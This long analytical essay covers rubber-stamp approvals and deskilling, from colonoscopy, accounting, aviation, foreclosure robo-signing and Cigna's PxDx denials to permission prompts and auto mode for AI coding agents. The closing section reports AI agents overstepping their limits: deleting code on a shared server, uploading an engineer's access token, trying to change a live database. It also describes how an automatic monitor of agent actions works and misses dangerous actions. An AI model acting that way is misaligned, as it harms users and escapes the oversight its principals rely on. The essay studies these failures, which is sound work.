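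The harm to patients is unclear. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Any adenomas they missed were therefore mostly less dangerous ones, although there were too few cancers to support a conclusion.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Even if the fall is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience do not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially when they still work without AI on many days. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on.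 If so, the problem is a lapse of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

A longer study in Japan found no such fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After exclusions and matching, the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. They also split the doctors into those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived and those who had found them in fewer.

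In rooms without AI, the doctors with better records improved over the three years, and the others showed no significant change. The doctors who improved may have learned from the software's marks, but doctors can improve for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered a single center and that its team included developers of the software. It also misdescribes the Polish study, saying that detection fell after doctors lost access to AI and that less experienced doctors were most affected. All the Polish doctors were experienced, and they were still using AI on other days.

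*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more of the larger and more dangerous growths in the rooms without AI, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. It argues convincingly that the difference is not due to chance, but an uneven split of patients could also produce it. Invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI. Either way, the adenoma detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill, because a doctor gets the same credit for a patient with one tiny adenoma as for a patient with a large one.

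*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors did at three Norwegian clinics in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp, meaning any growth on the bowel lining, of 5 mm or more. This measure does not require a laboratory test.

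| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those at the start. The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate mostly because several doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for this, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as at the start (1.03 times as high).

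For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times those before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that range would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study is therefore weak evidence against a lasting loss among experienced doctors. These doctors were also less likely to show a loss, because the software had not helped them, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. People who never relied on a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by using it.

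Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian result differed from the Polish one because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. If so, the effect may fade once the software is gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) But this doesn't explain why the Japanese doctors, who also worked with and without AI during the same period, did not get worse. Perhaps doctors slacken in the first few months and then adjust, which would barely show up in a three-year study. More likely, the change in patients and workload accounts for a good part of the Polish fall. To find out, researchers would need to follow a second group of doctors, over the same months, who never receive the software.

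### An accounting firm that forgot how to do a task

The accountants lost much more than attention. They worked for a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 employees that did other companies' books. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described what happened there in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to the case with more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

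The task was to record how a client's buildings, machines and cars lose value over time. In Finland a company may write off one amount in its accounts and another for tax. Someone has to keep track of the difference, which can build up over years until it is hard to trace. The firm bought software that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered what an item had cost and how to depreciate it. The software calculated both sets of figures and produced a report in the same format as the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask.

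The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped checking them. One recalled that when the tax office had a question, "I just copy-pasted the text." They also stopped keeping track of what the software did, although it had a function that explained its calculations. The firm had assigned one accountant to learn about changes in the tax rules and teach the others. A colleague remembered not paying attention in those sessions, since the software would handle the changes.

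Nobody noticed the loss because the software worked. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained, and the accountants had more time for other work. Managers encouraged them to attend outside training but did not require it, and never tested what they knew. The reports had so few errors that checking them would have caught almost nothing. The accountants were right to stop if checking is judged, as usual, by the effort it takes and the errors it catches, but checking also keeps people able to do the work.

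In 2015 the firm decided to move its accounting onto one system and dropped the specialized software. It had used that software for seven years according to the 2023 paper, and for more than a decade according to the 2018 one. The new system could not do the task, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They could not say which features they needed because they did not know everything the old software had been doing. Among other things, it had allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. An accountant told the researchers that the people planning the change had thought this was a "luxury feature" and left it out.

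Several months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been making the allocations. The firm could no longer recheck the work it had already sent out on its own, so it had to hire consultants from the company that sold the old software. They traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. If that company had gone out of business, correcting the errors would have been much harder.

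The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, discovered the problem by asking an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, a question any manager could have asked in the previous seven years. The accountant answered that the numbers came from the software's report.

### How the accountants relearned the work

The accountants could still open the old software to view longstanding clients' records, so they worked out its methods by comparing its past results with their own calculations. This was enough for the simpler cases. They also studied the tax rules and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm held workshops built around example cases and sent its accountants to courses run by the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The team wrote its own manuals as it went along.

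Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that experienced accountants were still struggling in November 2016, but that skills were clearly rising by mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the software. Relearning also took up time the firm had previously saved. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change.

Two of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived and had never mastered the harder cases by hand. Bainbridge had worried about successors like them. A reminder may be enough for someone who once knew a task, but these two needed a teacher. The best candidate, the accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules, left soon after the decision to drop the software.

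Only four people in the 2023 study had experienced the loss themselves, and the researchers relied on what those four remembered. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the years of automation, so "clearly rising" is a judgment based on interviews. The firm tried all the remedies at once, so it is also unclear which helped most.

The firm may still have come out ahead by automating the task, since it saved work for at least seven years and then had about two difficult ones. Its accounting manager thought profit margins were too thin to do without automation, though he was also glad that people understood the work again. The more avoidable error was dropping the software before finding out whether anyone could do the task without it. If the accountants had prepared a few clients' reports by hand while the old system was still running, comparing the two sets of results would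 have revealed the missing allocations.

### Which flying skills last

Pilots supervise automation for much of a flight but must be able to take over. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner (2014) tested whether they still can. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They flew with the automation on, then by hand, and then by hand without the flight director, a display that shows where to steer, according to *Use It or Lose It*, Werfelman's (2015) article for the Flight Safety Foundation. The researchers recorded how often a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

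The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the airplane well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display. Casner concluded that whether pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. A pilot who follows the flight and thinks about what should happen next gets some practice even with the autopilot on, unlike one who only waits for an alarm.

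The results agree with older research on pilots who had stopped flying for a while. Prophet found in 1976 that these pilots generally kept well-learned physical skills, but that mental skills such as remembering procedures and keeping their bearings got markedly worse within a few months. The pilots in the simulator had not stopped flying, though, so their mental skills may decline more slowly.

Casner's experiment can't show how fast unused skills fade, because the researchers tested the pilots at only one point in their careers and had no earlier results for comparison. Some pilots may always have been poor at navigating without a map. The researchers also didn't retrain the pilots to see how quickly they improved.

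US regulations require some manual practice. Under section 121.439 of the federal aviation rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. That mainly exercises the physical skills, which seem to last anyway. Section 121.423 comes closer to exercising the weaker mental skills. It requires pilots to practice several kinds of manual flying in a simulator every two years, including a departure and an arrival on instruments. But pilots can steer by hand while a map display shows where the airplane is, so the exercise need not involve the skill that Casner found weakest. Two years is also a long gap if mental skills can fade within months, although pilots take other regular checks in between.

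### What was lost, and how long it took to return

| | What people lost | How fast | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Probably attention, if anything | Within about three months in Poland; no decline over three years in Japan | Nobody has timed it; Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after AI |
| Accounting | Understanding of the whole task, including which steps existed | Unknown; it came to light months after the firm dropped the software | About two years to reach clear improvement, with courses and outside help |
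| Flying | Mental skills such as tracking position; physical control lasted | Unknown for pilots who use automation daily | Not tested |

There is very little evidence on recovery. None of these studies measured a loss of unaided skill and then measured the same people as they regained it. The Norwegian study could have done this, but it found no clear loss. The two-year figure comes from a handful of people at one firm, working on a task with unusually complicated rules. This research doesn't support a manager's promise that staff could take over again within a month, or a claim that they never could.

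The studies are more useful for deciding what people should practice. In both accounting and flying, people could still carry out familiar steps but had trouble knowing what to do next or what the automation had been doing for them. A short exercise in routine steps would miss this. It would be better for people to do whole cases, including awkward ones, and explain where each result came from. The FAA inspectors who kept issuing a few aircraft certificates a year were practicing a complete task, though nobody has measured whether a few a year is enough.

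Practice may not be enough, either. If the Polish doctors' attention did slip, it slipped even though they did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more unaided work than most organizations would schedule. An organization would therefore have to test unaided skill as well as require people to use it.

Such tests are easiest while the automation is still working. At the accounting firm, staff could have done some cases by hand and checked them against the software's reports. On days when doctors work without AI's help, a colonoscopy center could still run the software and record its marks without showing them to the doctor. Another doctor could then review the marks and count the adenomas that the first had missed. The estimated share of adenomas caught would depend much less on which patients came in that month. It would still leave out adenomas that never appeared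 on camera, so a doctor who had become careless about looking behind the folds of the bowel could score well.

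## Foreclosure papers and insurance denials: approvals signed without reading

The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for tax reports they had stopped checking. Employees of American mortgage companies and the health insurer Cigna also signed decisions they had hardly looked at, and outsiders relied on their signatures. Judges ordered foreclosures based on sworn statements from the mortgage companies. Cigna's patients had been promised that a doctor would decide whether their care was medically necessary.

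### What the mortgage signers swore to

In some US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose, that is, to take and sell the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit (a sworn written statement), usually signed by an employee of the mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments. The employee swears that they know the loan's records, that the borrower owes the stated amount, and that the attached copies of the loan papers are genuine. A notary certifies that the employee signed in person. If the borrower does not contest the case, the employee may be the last person who could notice a mistake.

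During the housing crisis, servicers and their law firms filled in standard forms from computer records and sent them in stacks to a few employees. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. In a Maine case, he said he checked the figures but did not look at the attached loan papers, and that no notary was present when he signed. A supervisor at JPMorgan Chase testified that her team of eight signed about 18,000 documents a month without personally checking the records, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

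In a month of 22 eight-hour days, the GMAC employee had at most 63 seconds for each document. The Chase team had almost five minutes for each, which is enough for some checking, but still didn't check them.

In September 2010, servicers halted foreclosures across the country after finding that they might have improperly signed or notarized court documents, according to *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Federal bank examiners then read about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. The borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, so the affidavits were probably right about the main point. But a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, because the borrower was protected by military service, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up with a trial plan for lower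 payments. A signer who checked only the amount owed would have missed all of this.

### Why nobody read the affidavits

GAO estimated that about 2.3 million first mortgages were in foreclosure in December 2010. That was 4.6% of about 50 million, up from 1% in early 2006. Servicers commonly paid their law firms a flat fee per foreclosure, so the firms earned nothing extra for careful work. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that own or guarantee many American mortgages, also set deadlines and could penalize servicers for delays.

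Few borrowers contested their cases. Some borrowers' lawyers exposed the signers' habits by questioning them under oath, but checking forms this way is expensive.

Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on whose losses are counted. When a servicer wrongly forecloses, the borrower bears most of the loss, and a servicer that expects few lawsuits can treat its own share as close to zero. A review that prevents far more loss overall than it costs can therefore still look like a waste of money to the company that has to do it.

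### Going back over the foreclosure files

In 2011 and 2012 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, signed orders with 16 mortgage servicers. For new cases, the servicers had to make sure that people who signed affidavits knew the facts or had reviewed the records. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) describes what the orders required for past cases: servicers had to hire consultants to search the files for errors, and had to compensate the borrowers they had harmed. Regulators called this the Independent Foreclosure Review, and it is a rare attempt to review past decisions again on a large scale.

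According to GAO, borrowers could request a review of their file if one of the servicers had taken foreclosure action on their main home in 2009 or 2010. Consultants also sampled the other eligible files. They looked for errors that had cost borrowers money and did not count an unread affidavit if its contents were correct, so the review could not have established how many affidavits had gone unread.

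The work was slow. The consultants had to apply different state foreclosure laws, federal law, and each servicer's own rules for modifying loans. Some reported 16,000 test questions, according to a summary of GAO's findings on Mondaq. Regulators kept extending the deadline for borrowers' requests, and GAO found that borrowers who applied as soon as they could waited nearly a year for an update. According to the law firm Goodwin Procter, GAO also concluded that the reviews' complexity and regulators' limited guidance and monitoring may have kept the program from meeting its goals. GAO recommended better oversight of the sampling and central monitoring of consistency, since two consultants could judge the same mistake differently.

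In January 2013 regulators began ending the reviews. They argued that finishing them would delay compensation and use up money that could go to borrowers. The consultants had already cost about $2 billion. By April 2013 only three servicers, with 450,000 borrowers between them, were still reviewing files, and later only one was. The others agreed to provide $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and $6 billion in other help such as loan modifications.

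The cash averaged about $890 per borrower. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000, depending on how far the foreclosure had gone and on other facts in the servicers' records. Most borrowers received money even though no one had finished checking whether the servicer had harmed them.

In April 2013 regulators said about 6.5% of completed files had errors that called for compensation, up from their earlier figure of 4.2%. That rate is a poor guide to all 4.4 million borrowers, because the completed files included many that borrowers had asked about and others from categories where regulators expected trouble. If it did hold for the whole group, about 286,000 borrowers would have been owed compensation, and the $3.9 billion would have given each of them about $13,600. The money was instead spread across everyone, so some of it went to people who had lost nothing, and many who had lost a great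 deal probably received too little.

### What the consultants could not reconstruct

Nobody established which of the 4.4 million borrowers the servicers had harmed, or how much each had lost, partly because the reviews stopped early and partly because the records were poor. *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* includes a comment that only a thorough review of "poorly maintained or incomplete servicer files" could have shown whether the payments matched the harm.

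More time and money would not have fully solved the problem of incomplete files. If a borrower had sent in pay slips to apply for lower payments and the servicer had lost them, the file would look the same as if the borrower had never applied. An employee reading it before the foreclosure could have called the borrower and asked. A consultant could also ask two or three years later, but by then the borrower might no longer have copies, and the servicer might already have sold the house.

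Regulators could have learned more about the total harm for much less money. If one team had judged a random sample of 2,000 files using one set of questions, an error rate of 6.5% would have had a margin of error of about one percentage point. Regulators could have done this for each main type of borrower and set the payments to match the average loss. This would not have identified the individuals who were harmed, but the payments regulators chose didn't either.

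### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were denying claims without opening the patients' files. Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," which compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

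According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

Before PxDx, Cigna often didn't review small claims. Former executives said paying a small bill was cheaper than denying it, because a nurse had to screen the claim and a doctor had to review it, and processing the denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying for the test "for all conditions without review." It estimated the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs.

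That is about $135 saved per denied claim. If a proper review had cost $200, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money by denying these claims. Cigna added the test to the list, and the denials saved money only because doctors could sign them without a proper review.

When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, the cost falls on the patient or the clinic that cannot collect, whereas the insurer or the employer that funds the plan bears the cost of a wrong payment. Cigna therefore had little financial reason to look for wrong denials, much as the servicers had little reason to look for wrong foreclosures. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described an insurer's reasoning as denying everything and seeing "which ones come back on appeal."

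### Cigna's answer

Cigna calls this account distorted. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. By its account, a clinic can appeal or resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, and clinics in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the denied service. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

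Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million immediately. Those fast payments benefit patients and clinics, but we can infer little from them about whether anyone reviewed the other 300,000 claims.

Cigna and its critics disagree about what the doctors did. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information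 before agreeing to a denial, and could work quickly because the policies already summarized the medical evidence. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The judge held that the plans' plain language does not support letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also thought that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds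 on a request cannot even oversee the software. Drozd had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

The patients lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claim for the denied benefits. Cigna says this was because they could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named, could not pursue the remaining claims because Cigna sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent them none.

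Two named plaintiffs remain in the case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a third, Abdulhussein Abbas, left in August 2026, by which time Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for representing a whole class of patients by October 29, 2026. The judge had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

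The California plaintiffs want money and an order to stop the practice, but they have not asked Cigna to reprocess the denied claims. A re-review would be easier here than it was for the foreclosures. Cigna can use its codes and denial letters to tell which claims went through PxDx. Doctors would have to supply the patients' records, but they had reasons to retain them. Deadlines are a bigger obstacle for patients. The plan of Randall Rentsch, a remaining plaintiff, gave members three years to sue for benefits. Cigna denied his claim in February 2018, and he says he learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article five years later.

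### What the law asks of the clinician

When Cigna signed these denials, California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule specifies who must decide but not what that person must review, so Cigna could argue that a doctor's sign-off was enough.

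The state's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who makes the decision must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and their individual circumstances. Cigna (2025) formally denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but that argument would probably not help the company under the new law, which covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools."

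Other states have passed similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has barred the firms that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make even part of a decision against a patient. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

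California therefore requires evidence as well as a signature, and Arizona requires the doctor to exercise judgment. None of the three states sets a minimum review time, which is probably wise, since a doctor can settle some claims in seconds and needs an hour for others. But a regulator will struggle to tell whether a doctor considered a patient's history. The best evidence would be a log of which records the doctor opened, which an insurer could reasonably keep. These laws also generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them.

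### When a quick approval is justified

Cigna's best argument is that its staff did the careful thinking before any claim arrived. They had reviewed the research and listed, for example, more than 200 diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test. If the only question is whether a code is on the list, a doctor has nothing to add, and a quick signature does no harm. By the same reasoning, a bank can reasonably skip comparing signatures on small checks.

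However, the bank doesn't tell its customers that someone compared the signatures, but Cigna's plans promised that a doctor would decide whether care was medically necessary. Medical necessity can depend on facts about the patient that a code leaves out. ProPublica reports that Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because of bone pain, and a $350 test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

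One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests asking, for any quick approval, whether the reviewer had information that could change the decision and was free to act on it. If neither was true, the signature is a rubber stamp even when the decision is right. An organization that wants to skip the review should say so and have evidence that errors are rare.

### Three indicators, and how they mislead

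Time per case, the most striking of the usual indicators, can rule out a real review, because nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But that figure is an average, and a doctor who spent a full minute on one claim in every 50 and signed the other 49 without looking at them would have the same average. Longer times prove little about whether a review was real, as the Chase team's five minutes per document showed.

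Managers can also use review times to discourage careful work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who decided whether to approve care in advance, a different task from PxDx. She caught errors such as a wrong body part and a newborn's mother listed as the patient. She said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. A minimum review time wouldn't guarantee careful work either, because a doctor can leave a file open and do something else.

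The approval rate is easy to misread here because the doctor is approving a proposed denial. Cigna's figure of 94% is the share of claims that the software paid without a doctor. To judge the doctors, we would need to know how often they refused to sign a denial, but that number is in neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report. Even a record of signing every denial would be as ambiguous as the override rates for drug warnings. A user's record of approving nearly every request from an AI agent is ambiguous in the same way.

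Reversals on appeal seem more informative, since someone has looked at the case again. ProPublica reported a congressional committee chair's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare. Patients appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 16% of all denials. But nobody looked again at the 80% of denials that patients did not appeal. If all of those were right, the share that should have been reversed is 16%, and if all were wrong, it is 96%. The share is probably nearer 16%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

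The range is wider still when fewer people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. Across many American insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS. Patients who don't appeal may accept the decision, or they may rather pay a few hundred dollars than fight it. The count may also miss clinics that resubmit a claim with a new code.

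A high reversal rate doesn't prove the first reviewer was careless, either. Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when they receive new information, and a careful doctor would do the same. A low rate can mean the people who hear appeals are also signing without reading. Van Terheyden's denial would have counted as correct if he had given up after his first appeal.

An insurer could avoid most of these problems by sending a random sample of denials, appealed or not, to outside doctors with the patients' full records. A sample of 400 would give the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. At $300 a case, the review would cost $120,000. If the doctors found 20% of the sample wrong, that would imply about 60,000 wrong denials among Cigna's 300,000. If they found almost none, Cigna would have good evidence that its list works, though it would still have promised its patients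 that a doctor would decide.

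## Permission prompts for AI coding agents: from human approval to an automatic check

Nobody outside Cigna knows what share of wrong denials its doctors would have caught by reading the files. Programmers who use AI agents also approve one request after another, but Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, planted dangerous requests and counted how many people stopped them. It then automated most of the approvals.

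### What a coding agent asks permission to do

A coding agent is an AI agent that does programming tasks. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it stops and shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it or turn off further prompts for similar commands.

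Agents sometimes go further than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes cases from the company's incident log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted versions of the code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer who reads the code afterwards can miss them.

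### How people answer the prompts

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the March account, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Anthropic thinks the figure suggests that many people approve by reflex. They may well do so, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, just as a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

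Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans are among the most informative things agents show their users, while requests to run single commands, the most common kind, are the least informative. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever code that file contains. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to edit it, since the option reads "No, keep planning" and the user then tells Claude what to change. Many users who rejected a plan probably wanted a different design and saw no danger in the first one.

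Many users had arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

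Someone who writes a standing permission has decided to stop reviewing, unlike someone who approves prompts without reading them, but may have done so more from weariness than from confidence in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Of the 290 incident reports it analyzes, 80 involved actions that the user had let through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. These counts don't show which habit is riskier, because nobody knows how many people did the same things without an incident.

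In an independent survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues in August and September 2026, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve at least one kind this way (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

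Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than others did. These results are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without a close look can be reasonable. But they agree with Anthropic's usage data, and they come from researchers who were not selling an agent.

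### Interruptions in place of approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the same habits. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

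Watching an agent work and stopping it at the right moment could be better oversight than approving every action without reading it, which protects nobody. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Intervening after the agent has acted can still be soon enough, because most actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible.

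However, most interruptions seem to be about getting the task right. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have done that. Developers in the survey gave similar answers: 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

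The increase is also small compared with the refusals it may have replaced. If a turn contains four prompts and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, the user would refuse at least one in about 11% of turns. If that user then switches the prompts off and interrupts in an extra 4% of turns, the user stops the agent less often than before.

The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published had averaged about five a day. Users also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who often has three or four sessions going at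 once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The February figures are decent evidence that experienced users steer their agents more, but weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous command.

### How the automatic check works

Until 2026, a Claude Code user who was tired of prompts could turn them off or confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, which took work to set up. Auto mode is a third choice. A second AI model judges the agent's actions in place of the user, roughly as follows:

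1. The user's own rules settle the cases they cover, except that the program sets aside rules broad enough to allow any code.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project mostly go ahead unchecked, since programmers can usually undo edits there.
3. The second model examines almost everything else. It looks for kinds of harm such as mass deletion or sending private data elsewhere, and asks whether the user authorized the action.
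4. If it blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

In the March version, a quick filter checked each action first, and a slower stage rechecked whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With only 52 cases, the true figure for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

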